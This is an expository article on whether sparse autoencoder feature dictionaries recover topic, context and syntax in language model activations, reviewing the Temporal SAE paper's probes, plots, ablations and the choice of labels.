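# Testing whether feature dictionaries recover topic, context and syntax in language model activations

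## Feature dictionaries and what it means to recover structure

A feature dictionary rewrites the long vector of numbers that a language model computes internally at each word as a short list of active features, in the hope that a person can understand each one. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One way to judge a dictionary is to label each word of a text, independently of the model, with its topic, the document it came from and its part of speech, then check whether the features separate those labels. A dictionary can pass this test in at least three senses, and passing in one sense does not guarantee passing in the others.

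### From text to features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the activation. Layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation for the word "plants" can encode the passage's topic and the word's role in the sentence as well as the word itself. The activation has 768 numbers in Pythia-160m and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two small open models that recur in this literature.

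Single numbers in that vector rarely have one clear meaning. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few directions at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j ,$$

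where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are feature directions, most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero, and $m$ is much larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$.

An SAE is an attempt to learn such a decomposition from activations alone. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

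The encoder turns the activation into $m$ feature values $\mathbf{z}$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their values, and the sum (plus a constant offset) is the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small:

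$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Early SAEs used the sum of the absolute feature values as $S$, but this penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be active. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values at each token.

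Two later designs serve as the standard baselines. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced one of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token. During training, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. In one of the paper's dictionaries, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

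*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs, which nest several dictionaries inside one. The first $m_1$ features must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size. Early features therefore have to be broad while later ones can specialise, but reconstruction is slightly worse.

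Neither design uses the order of the tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the BatchTopK objective amounts to assuming that the codes of different tokens are drawn independently. Temporal SAEs, covered in the next section, drop that assumption by training some features to stay similar across neighbouring tokens.

### Topic, context and syntax

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate the structure they hope to find with the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." Suppose it comes from question 12 of a set of exam questions. Some of its words then carry these labels:

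| Word | Topic label | Context label | Syntactic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | biology | question 12 | noun |
| is | biology | question 12 | auxiliary verb |
| plants | biology | question 12 | noun |
| convert | biology | question 12 | verb |
| into | biology | question 12 | preposition |

Semantic structure is what the text is about. Its label, the topic, stays the same throughout a biology passage and recurs in other biology passages. Contextual structure ties together tokens from the same passage, so its label also stays the same throughout a passage but appears in no others. Syntactic structure concerns grammar. Its label changes from word to word, and the same few values appear in every document. Bhalla and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They used each question's category as the topic label and its identifier as the context label,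 and labeled parts of speech with the software library spaCy. Topic and context overlap because each question belongs to exactly one category, so its identifier determines its topic.

### What a probe is

Researchers usually train a probe to find out whether a vector carries a label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier $g$ that maps a model's intermediate representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ to a property $z$, such as a part-of-speech tag. Training changes the probe but not the language model. A typical probe is a logistic regression, which converts weighted sums of its inputs into a probability for each label. To test a dictionary, researchers give the probe the feature values instead of the raw activation, train it on some labelled tokens and score it on others. A $k$-sparse probe is limited to $k$ selected features.

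Belinkov stresses that a probe's score depends on the choice of classifier and the labelled dataset as well as on the model. A high score also does not show whether the model uses the information, since the probe learns separately from the model's own task.

### Three meanings of "recover"

When someone writes that a dictionary recovers topic, the sentence can mean any of the following.

- Decodability: a probe can predict the topic from the feature values.
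- Dominance: topic governs the distances between feature vectors, so tokens on one topic lie close together and far from the rest.
- Correspondence: particular features stand for particular topics, so that an active "biology" feature means the token comes from a text on biology.

A probe measures decodability. Two-dimensional plots and clustering scores mainly provide evidence about dominance. When people call a dictionary interpretable, they usually want correspondence, which has to be checked one feature at a time.

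A toy case with three invented dictionaries shows how much these can differ. The tokens come in equal numbers from texts on biology, history, law and maths, and each is a noun or a verb.

| Dictionary | Feature values | Topic decodable by a linear probe | Topic dominates distances | Features correspond to topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Feature A is 1 for law and maths; feature B is 1 for history and maths; a verb feature is 10 on verbs | yes | no | no |
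| Graded | One feature is 0 for biology, 10 for history, 20 for law, 30 for maths; a verb feature is 1 on verbs | not for history or law | yes | no |
| Patchy | Each topic has its own feature, with value 1 on a tenth of that topic's tokens; a verb feature is 10 on verbs | barely | no | yes |

A probe can easily identify topics in the crossed dictionary because each topic follows a simple rule. History, for example, is "B on, A off". But a history noun lies only 1 unit from a biology noun and 10 units from a history verb, so a plot would show two clouds, one of nouns and one of verbs. The dictionary also has no feature that marks just one topic.

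The graded dictionary has tight, well-separated topic groups. Tokens on the same topic are at most 1 apart, and tokens on different topics are at least 10 apart. But a linear yes-or-no probe can't isolate history, because that takes both a lower and an upper cut-off on the same feature, and a linear probe has only one. Its best accuracy is 75 per cent, the same as always answering "no". A more flexible probe would succeed easily, so whether a topic is decodable depends on the kind of probe used.

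In the patchy dictionary, the biology feature fires only on biology tokens, so a person who takes its firing as a sign of biology is always right. But it doesn't fire on nine in ten biology tokens, and a four-way probe reaches only 32.5 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent by guessing. A stricter definition of correspondence would also require the feature to fire on every biology token, and under that definition correspondence implies decodability. Much of the disagreement over what dictionaries find depends on which definition a writer uses.

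These gaps also appear in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to report two properties at once: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly on held-out data. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, split entirely by the easy property, so anyone relying on the plot would have missed the hard one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap without closing it. The experiment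 concerns raw activations in a small network, but the same caution applies to feature vectors, because distances between them also weight each feature by how much its value varies.

Decodability without correspondence has a formal treatment in work on disentangled representations, which are representations that keep separate causes of variation in separate coordinates. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, start from a probe and record how much each coordinate $i$ contributes to predicting each of $K$ factors. Scaled to sum to one, those contributions form a distribution $P_i$, and the coordinate's disentanglement score is

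$$D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i),$$

where $H_K$ is the entropy with logarithms to base $K$. A coordinate that helps predict a single factor scores 1, and one that contributes equally to all of them scores 0. If every coordinate is an even linear mixture of the factors, a linear probe recovers the factors perfectly while disentanglement is 0, the worst possible value. A companion score, completeness, runs the other way and asks how many coordinates one factor needs. The pair is useful here because correspondence can fail in either direction: a feature may mix several topics, or a topic may be scattered over many features.

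Sparse training tends to cause the scattering. In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a general feature for punctuation marks breaks up in a larger dictionary into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. A related fault, feature absorption, is a milder form of the patchy dictionary: the general feature remains but no longer fires on some of the cases it should cover. One of their small dictionaries had a feature for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a larger dictionary, the matching feature stopped firing on "Lily" because a specialised feature covered that name instead.

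### What reconstruction error leaves open

SAE papers routinely report reconstruction quality as explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ captures. A high figure doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right features, because the error depends only on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, while dominance and correspondence depend on the feature values $\mathbf{z}$, and very different values can produce the same $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Delisle and Tan (2026) give an example in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A dictionary can rebuild a single strong direction exactly with one feature that points along it, or with several features that point partly along it and whose sideways components cancel.

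Decodability is tied a little more closely to reconstruction. If the reconstruction error were zero, a linear probe could read from $\mathbf{z}$ anything it could read from $\mathbf{x}$, because $\mathbf{x}$ would be a linear function of $\mathbf{z}$. But the three dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues compared on Gemma-2-2B explained only 75 or 76 per cent of the variance, and a property that accounts for as little variance as the hard one in the Lampinen experiment could be lost in the remainder. Although the three dictionaries reconstructed activations almost equally well, they differed markedly in how well probes could read topic and context from them.

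The share of variance explained can also overstate how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of many models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance because a few activation values are enormous. Let $w_1$ be the fraction of variance along that direction. Once a dictionary has captured the direction, the unexplained share of the other variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They measured $w_1$ at 0.934 in Pythia-160M and 0.781 in Gemma-2-2B, so the multipliers are roughly 15 and 4.6. Because $w_1$ varies with the layer and the text, these multipliers do not transfer directly to other papers' dictionaries.

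The most direct test of whether good reconstruction implies correct features uses artificial data, where the correct features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while the other three designs, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. The difficulty of the data cannot fully explain these failures. Random directions packed this densely may be harder to separate than whatever a language model uses, but in an easier version, with all features equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of the directions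 while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200, even though it reconstructed the data about as well as the other designs that failed.

No such answer key exists for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that correlated or hierarchical factors can support substantively different decompositions of the same activations, and that there is no agreed inventory of features to check them against. In the punctuation example, nothing in the activations obviously determines whether the true feature is "comma", "punctuation mark" or both. Retraining does not settle the matter either. Delisle and Tan cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which about 70 per cent of features changed when only the random starting point did. Matryoshka training orders features from broad to specific but, according to *Attribution-Guided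 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), does not guarantee that the same features return from one run to the next.

Topic, context and syntax labels are attractive because people can assign them without first deciding what the model's features are. But the labels still come from outside the model, so a dictionary that divides biology into genetics, ecology and plant physiology may match a "biology" label less well than one that groups them together, even if the finer division is closer to what the model computes.

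## The three-label test of Temporal SAEs

Researchers normally use topic, context and syntax labels after training, to check what a dictionary has learned. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to influence what it learns, without giving it any labels. Neighbouring words usually share a topic but often differ in grammatical role, so they trained one part of their Temporal SAE's dictionary to change little from each token to the next. They then used the three labels to check whether that part had learned topic and context.

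### Slow meaning, fast syntax

The method assumes that a speaker choosing the next word draws on high-level information, such as subject and intent, and on low-level information specific to that word, such as its grammatical gender. The activation at token $t$ is then some function of both, $\mathbf{x}_t = g(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{l}_t)$, where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the high-level information and $\mathbf{l}_t$ is the low-level information.

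Bhalla and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that $\mathbf{h}_t$ stays roughly the same across all tokens of one text. The second is that $\mathbf{h}_t$ almost determines the activation without help:

$$\|g(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{0}) - \mathbf{x}_t\| \le \epsilon .$$

Low-level information supplies only the remainder. An earlier preprint also assumed that the two contributions add up and that the low-level part is orthogonal to the high-level part. The conference version drops both assumptions.

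The idea has a precedent in a 2004 model by Griffiths and colleagues, who argued that semantic dependencies reach across a document while syntactic ones are mostly short. Their model combined a topic model, in which the words of a document share a subject, with a chain of grammatical states, each dependent on the one before.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has exceptions on both sides. A text's language, register and formatting can stay the same for pages even though they are not its topic, and the sense of each word changes as quickly as its part of speech. The high-level content of a long text may also change. *Priors in Time* reports that the "conceptual dimensionality" of language model activations grows systematically over a text, which suggests that more concepts become involved as the text goes on. This is less of a problem for the training method than for the theory, because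 the standard method only compares adjacent tokens.

### The training objective

A Temporal SAE reserves the first 20 per cent of its features for high-level information and leaves the other 80 per cent for low-level information. With 16,000 features, the high-level group has about 3,200. Let $\mathbf{z}_t$ be all the feature values at token $t$, $\mathbf{u}_t$ the values of the high-level features alone, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{high}}$ the decoder columns that belong to them. The reconstruction loss is a Matryoshka loss with two levels:

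$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|\mathbf{x}_t - (\mathbf{W}_{\text{high}}\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\|_2^2 + \|\mathbf{x}_t - (\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}_t + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\|_2^2 .$$

The high-level features have to rebuild the activation on their own, in line with the second assumption, while the low-level features only have to correct the remaining error.

Nothing so far involves time. For that, Bhalla and colleagues load activations in pairs, each consisting of a token and its immediate predecessor, and shuffle the pairs so that a batch mixes many texts. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level features of the token in pair $i$ and those of the predecessor in pair $j$. Cosine similarity depends on the direction of two vectors but not on their length. The contrastive loss is then

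$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{\exp S_{ii}}{\sum_{j}\exp S_{ij}} + \log\frac{\exp S_{ii}}{\sum_{j}\exp S_{ji}}\right).$$

The first fraction compares a token's similarity to its own predecessor with its similarity to every predecessor in the batch. The loss falls as the token becomes more similar to its own predecessor relative to the others. The second fraction compares each predecessor's similarity to the token that follows it with its similarity to every such token in the batch. The total loss is $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$, with $\alpha = 1$ in all the main experiments.

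The denominators in the contrastive loss penalize high-level features that take the same values everywhere. Such features would satisfy a loss that only pulled neighbours together, but here they make every fraction equal to $1/N$, which is no better than picking a predecessor at random. To do better, the features have to be similar within a pair and different between pairs.

### How the test was set up

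Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. Each dictionary has 16,000 features, with 20 active per token on average. They chose these settings to match dictionaries already on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features.

The baselines are a BatchTopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and the raw activations. The Matryoshka SAE is the most informative of these because it has the same 20/80 division as the Temporal SAE and differs from it mainly in the contrastive term.

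The researchers passed MMLU questions through the language model, kept the last 20 tokens of each question, and labeled each token with its question category, question ID and spaCy part of speech. They looked at the results in two ways.

The first was t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. The researchers used it to plot the feature vectors, then coloured the same points by each label in turn.

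The second was a set of probes on 1, 5, 10 and 20 selected features, plus a logistic regression on all of them. They selected features by the difference in mean value between tokens with and without a given label in the training set. The probe on all features has an advantage over the one on raw activations because it has many more inputs. They repeated the probes on Wikipedia and on FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by subject area.

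The paper omits two details that affect the result. One is the prompt format. MMLU questions come with four answer options, and if the prompt ends with them, the last 20 tokens may be mostly option letters and short answers. In a separate demonstration on a biology question, Bhalla and colleagues noticed feature values rising and falling with each answer option, so that text included the options. They do not say whether the label test used the same format.

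The other missing detail is how Bhalla and colleagues divided tokens between training and testing the probes. For the context label, every question in the test set must also supply training tokens, because a classifier cannot identify a question that was absent from its training data. For topic, they could have kept whole questions out of training or split each question's tokens between the two sets. Splitting the tokens makes the test much easier, because a probe can recognise a question from its training tokens and give the category it memorised for that question. They point readers to a public code repository, which may contain both details.

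### What the plots and probes showed

In the plots for Pythia-160m, the Temporal SAE's high-level features cluster by category, with visible groups for European history, professional medicine and formal logic. They also cluster by question, including one cluster for a question about a Rudyard Kipling poem and another for a question about the probability of a pair in a three-card hand. The low-level features group by part of speech instead, with articles, nouns and punctuation in separate areas. Like the low-level features, the Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries show clear clusters for grammar and little structure for topic or question. Raw activations show a mixture of all three.

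Bhalla and colleagues report that the probe results match the plots. The Temporal SAE beat both other dictionaries on topic and context, and lost little or nothing on syntax. They found the same ordering in both language models and on all three datasets.

Almost all of these accuracies appear only as points on charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state, but the axes show the rough level. For topic with Gemma-2-2B, the axis runs from 0.65 to 0.95 on MMLU, 0.4 to 0.7 on Wikipedia and 0.2 to 0.5 on FineFineWeb. Topic recovery therefore looks best on MMLU, although scores also depend on how many categories a dataset has and how similar they are.

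As a third line of evidence, Bhalla and colleagues measured the smoothness of features. For every feature that fires in a text, they took the largest change in its value between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, and averaged the results over features and texts. Lower values mean smoother features. The table also includes the autointerpretation score, which measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature is active.

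| Model | Dictionary | Smoothness, all features | First 20% | Other 80% | Autointerpretation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

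Overall, the Temporal SAE is hardly smoother than the others, because training made its high-level features steadier but its low-level features jumpier. This shows that the loss had its intended effect on new text, but the steadiness of the high-level features does not show that they capture meaning. The size of the effect also depends on how smoothness is measured. A measure based on Fourier analysis, which compares fast with slow fluctuations, gave 0.75 for the high-level group and 0.77 for the matching Matryoshka group, while a wavelet version gave 3.85 and 7.94.

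The Temporal SAE separated topic and context better, but its features were no easier to describe, since its autointerpretation scores were no higher on either model. Its score was slightly lower on Pythia-160m, but this means little because the standard deviations are around 0.16, and Bhalla and colleagues call the scoring very noisy. They also tested for feature absorption, where the Temporal SAE scored 0.24 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.22 (lower is better). They write that the Temporal SAE has fewer split features, but their table shows slightly more, 2.19 against 1.96. Both differences are small relative to the spread in the results.

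In the most vivid demonstration, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question about herbicide, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups, then plotted the eight most active Temporal SAE features. Different features switched on and off near the joins, whereas features of the baseline dictionaries switched on and off from token to token or stayed on throughout. One of the eight features had the description "Math concepts", but others had "Formal language", "Numbers and years" and "Quoted speech and text within quotations". These are properties of style or format, so slow features are not always topics, as expected from the exceptions to the hypothesis.

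Some features also kept firing after a join, even though they no longer applied to the text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains information about the earlier passage and that the dictionary exposes it. If they are right, a feature can accurately reflect information the model retains but not describe the current text. Scoring the feature against topic labels would count this firing as an error.

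They also trained a Temporal SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model, for a fifth of the usual number of steps. The t-SNE plots showed similar patterns.

### What the ablations changed

The clearest numbers come from four altered versions of the Temporal SAE for Pythia-160m. Each entry below is the difference from the standard version. The three label columns give the change in accuracy on MMLU data for probes that use five features.

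| Variant | Variance explained | Features alive | High-level smoothness | Topic | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier token as the pair | 0.00 | -0.05 | 0.00 | -0.02 | +0.11 | -0.10 |
| 50/50 split | -0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | -0.08 |
| 10/90 split | 0.00 | -0.07 | -0.02 | -0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| No contrastive term | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 | -0.07 | -0.10 | +0.01 |

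For the last row, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a simple penalty on change, $\alpha\|\mathbf{u}_t - \mathbf{u}_{t-1}\|_2^2$, rather than removing the temporal loss entirely. The other columns are consistent with this. With no temporal loss, the result should resemble the Matryoshka baseline, whose fraction of alive features is 0.02 higher than the standard Temporal SAE's and whose smoothness value is 0.03 higher. The last row differs from the standard Temporal SAE by 0.06 and 0.07 on these two measures.

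So the losses of 0.07 on topic and 0.10 on context measure only the value of comparing a token with other texts, beyond that of pulling neighbours together. Measuring the value of temporal training as a whole requires comparing the Temporal and Matryoshka curves in the charts. In the same row, the high-level features came out rougher than those of the Matryoshka SAE, although a penalty on change should make features smoother. The paper doesn't explain this, and until someone does, the row is weak evidence about why the contrastive form works better.

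In the first row, each token was paired with one drawn at random from up to 24 tokens back instead of its immediate predecessor. If the method works by picking out slowly changing meaning, a longer span should help with topic at least as much as with context. Instead, context rose by 0.11, topic fell by 0.02 and syntax fell by 0.10. The 50/50 split had a similar effect, with context up by 0.09, topic up by only 0.02 and syntax down by 0.08. Bhalla and colleagues present the random-pair variant as a reasonable choice for some uses, and it may be, but its results show that the standard version's small loss in syntax depends on comparing immediate neighbours. One plausible reason for the loss is that the number of active features per token is fixed at about 20, so when more of them hold steady across a passage, fewer are left to represent the current word.

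All four rows come from one small model, one dataset and one probe size, and they have no error bars. Differences of about 0.1 are large enough to take seriously, but those of 0.01 or 0.02 are not. Repeating the test with several random starting points would show how reliable the larger differences are.

### How close the training loss is to the context label

The context label marks which text a token comes from. During training, the contrastive loss compares two tokens from one text with tokens drawn mostly from other texts, and it falls when the two from the same text are the most alike. Minimizing this loss is nearly the same task as predicting the context label. Bhalla and colleagues correctly describe the training as having no explicit semantic signal, but it does have a contextual one.

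A small invented batch shows which kind of feature the loss favours. It has four pairs of adjacent tokens, each from a different text, with two pairs from biology and two from history. In each subject, one pair is an article followed by a noun and the other is a noun followed by a verb. Suppose exactly one high-level feature is active at each token, always with the same value, so two tokens have a similarity of 1 if they share a feature and 0 if they don't.

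| What the features mark | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 |
| Nothing (one feature always on) | 2.77 |
| Topic | 2.01 |
| Document | 1.49 |

Topic features do much better on the loss than grammatical ones, as Bhalla and colleagues intended, but document features do better still. If a batch contains two biology texts, topic features make a token from one resemble the preceding token from the other as much as its own. The loss penalizes that resemblance because it pushes apart any two texts in a batch, even texts on the same subject. Like the loss, a context label separates the two biology texts, whereas a topic label puts them in one class.

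A real dictionary cannot give every document its own feature, because it has about 3,200 high-level features for far more documents, and the reconstruction loss requires those features to describe activations in general. To tell texts apart, it needs reusable properties such as topic, style, format and language. Combinations of these properties can identify a passage without any feature being specific to it. This explains how a loss aimed at telling texts apart can also improve the recovery of topic, and why topic might improve less than the ability to tell texts apart.

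The context score is therefore best read as a check that training generalised. Success was not guaranteed, because the test questions come from a different dataset and their IDs were not used in training. But a gain over dictionaries trained without any such loss is close to what one would expect, and it is little evidence that the features have become more meaningful. The random-pair variant, which has the highest context score in the table, is trained in a way that is even closer to the test. It trains on pairs of tokens up to 24 positions apart, and any two of the last 20 tokens of a question are at most 19 positions apart.

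The topic result is better evidence for the method, though a probe could in principle score well on topic just by identifying the question. The ablations weaken this explanation for the small probes, because topic accuracy did not rise when context accuracy rose by 0.11. Five features are also too few to recognise many questions individually. A probe on all 16,000 features does not have this limit, so if tokens from the same question were in both the training and test sets, part of its topic accuracy could come from memorising questions.

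### Why the plots and the probes disagree about syntax

Bhalla and colleagues trained separate probes on the high-level and low-level features to test the clean split that the plots suggest, with topic and context in the high-level features and syntax in the low-level ones. The results support only part of that split. According to an appendix, the high-level group does carry more information about topic and context, but "syntactic information is equally spread between high- and low-level features", so part of speech is as easy to predict from one group as from the other. In the main text, they report less precisely that the results confirm the specialisation.

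Both findings can be true, because the plots depend on distances between tokens, while the probes test whether a label can be decoded. Suppose that in a high-level group, a topic feature has the value 10 throughout a passage, and either a noun feature or a verb feature has the value 1, depending on the word. A noun and a verb from the same passage are then 1.4 apart, and two nouns from passages on different topics are 14.1 apart. Any plot that preserves neighbours will group these tokens by topic, even though a probe will identify the part of speech every time.

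The contrastive loss does little to remove such features. The noun and the verb in this example already have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so deleting the grammatical features would barely improve the loss. The reconstruction loss favors keeping them, because the high-level features have to rebuild the whole activation on their own, and the activation contains grammatical information. Bhalla and colleagues likewise attribute the even spread to the Matryoshka part of the training. Their second assumption, that high-level information is nearly enough to reconstruct the activation, therefore works against the separation they hoped for.

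In the Matryoshka SAE, the first 20 per cent of features account for nearly all the probe accuracy on every label, and the remaining 80 per cent predict even syntax much less well. In the Temporal SAE, the low-level features predict part of speech well by themselves. The contrastive loss seems to have given them grammatical information without removing it from the high-level features.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that someone monitoring a model for unsafe content could concentrate on high-level (semantic) features, while someone working on poetry or code could concentrate on local ones. Their results support using the high-level features to find topic and context, but not assuming that those features are free of syntax. A classifier trained on the high-level features of a safety dataset could still learn grammatical patterns that happen to be common in the unsafe examples.

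## Choosing labels for topic, context and syntax

The three labels are easy to obtain for MMLU questions, but each is a proxy for something broader and correlates with other properties of the text. A dictionary can score well on a label by capturing one of those other properties.

### Topic

Each MMLU category is an exam, so its questions share a level and a style as well as a subject. Professional medicine questions typically describe a patient, then ask for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment. European history questions quote a source text, and many formal logic questions ask the reader to translate a sentence into symbols. In Bhalla and colleagues' plots, the Temporal SAE's high-level features cluster by category, but the plots cannot show whether this is due to subject or format.

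MMLU's "moral scenarios" category is an extreme case. Every question has the same four answer options, all combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". If the prompt includes the options, its last 20 tokens are nearly identical across questions, so a feature that responds to this wording would be enough to identify the category.

MMLU's categories also make it possible to partly separate subject matter from level, style and syllabus, because biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and computer science each have a high-school and a college category. A probe that distinguishes high-school biology from college biology cannot rely on the broad subject, so its accuracy indicates how much information the features carry about those other differences. Merging the two categories gives a label closer to subject matter.

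Vocabulary is harder to separate from topic, because people express topics largely through word choice. A feature that fires only on "enzyme" helps a probe recognise biology, although it carries little information about the rest of the passage. Controls for token identity address this problem directly, but the choice of label also affects how serious it is.

Web-domain labels, such as the subject areas in FineFineWeb, cover more varied prose than exams do, but they have their own confounds. Recipes contain lists of ingredients, and sports pages are full of names and scores. Web-scale collections are too large to label by hand, so the labels usually come from an automatic classifier, which may itself rely on vocabulary. Pages also contain menus and adverts unrelated to their domain. Web labels may be most useful in combination with exam labels, because a biology probe trained on MMLU and tested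 on web pages cannot score well by detecting the format of exam questions.

Topic models produce labels without predefined categories. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the classic version, a topic is a probability distribution over words and a document is a mixture of topics. The model generates each word by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. Fitting it to a collection might show that an article is 70 per cent genetics and 30 per cent statistics, which is often more realistic than a single category. But LDA uses only word counts, so a dictionary whose features track individual words should predict its labels well, which makes the labels a poor test of whether features represent more than individual words.

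Human annotators can label text directly, sentence by sentence if necessary. They can also label passages chosen to break the usual link between topic and style, such as a chemistry lesson told as a fairy tale. The work is slow, and annotators disagree. If two annotators agree on 85 per cent of passages, a probe that matches one of them on 84 per cent agrees with that annotator about as often as the other does, so there is little point in seeking a closer match.

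Researchers also need to choose how detailed the labels should be. Suppose a probe assigns 60 per cent of tokens to the right one of 50 fine topics, which are grouped into ten broad subjects of five topics each. If it mostly confuses related topics such as genetics and cell biology, the same predictions might be 90 per cent accurate on the broad subjects. If its errors are spread evenly across the other 49 topics, that figure is only about 63 per cent. Scoring the same predictions at both levels shows which kind of error the probe makes and takes almost no extra computation.

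### Treating the features themselves as topics

Researchers can also start from the features and check whether they form sensible topics. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that an SAE's features are best understood as thematic components that combine to explain a text, rather than as single concepts that could be used to steer a model. Their experiments on text use document embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole document, instead of one activation per token.

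They adapt LDA to such vectors. Each document still has a mixture of topics $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, but a topic is now a direction, and the embedding $\mathbf{e}$ is a sum of contributions from the topics plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the contributions are many and small, if all contributions from one topic point the same way, and if topics contribute independently, the model simplifies to

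$$\mathbf{e} = s\,\mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\theta} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the topic directions, $s$ is the total strength of the contributions and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the noise. Let $\mathbf{a} = s\boldsymbol{\theta}$ be the amount of each topic. Girrbach and Akata then assume that all mixtures are equally likely in advance and that $s$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$. The most probable strength and mixture for a given embedding are those that minimise

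$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{a}\|_2^2 + \beta\|\mathbf{a}\|_1, \qquad \mathbf{a} \ge 0 .$$

Early SAEs used this loss, which penalises the sum of the absolute feature values. A similar derivation for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs replaces the assumption of many small contributions with a hard limit on the number of active topics.

The derivation explains why an SAE can work as a topic model, but it would still hold if the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ represented parts of speech instead of themes. Features of document embeddings are likely to be themes because an embedding summarises a document, although Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style. A token's activation contains much more information about the current word and its grammar. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka features that Bhalla and colleagues plotted grouped tokens by part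 of speech, so the topic-model interpretation of document features does not necessarily apply to token features.

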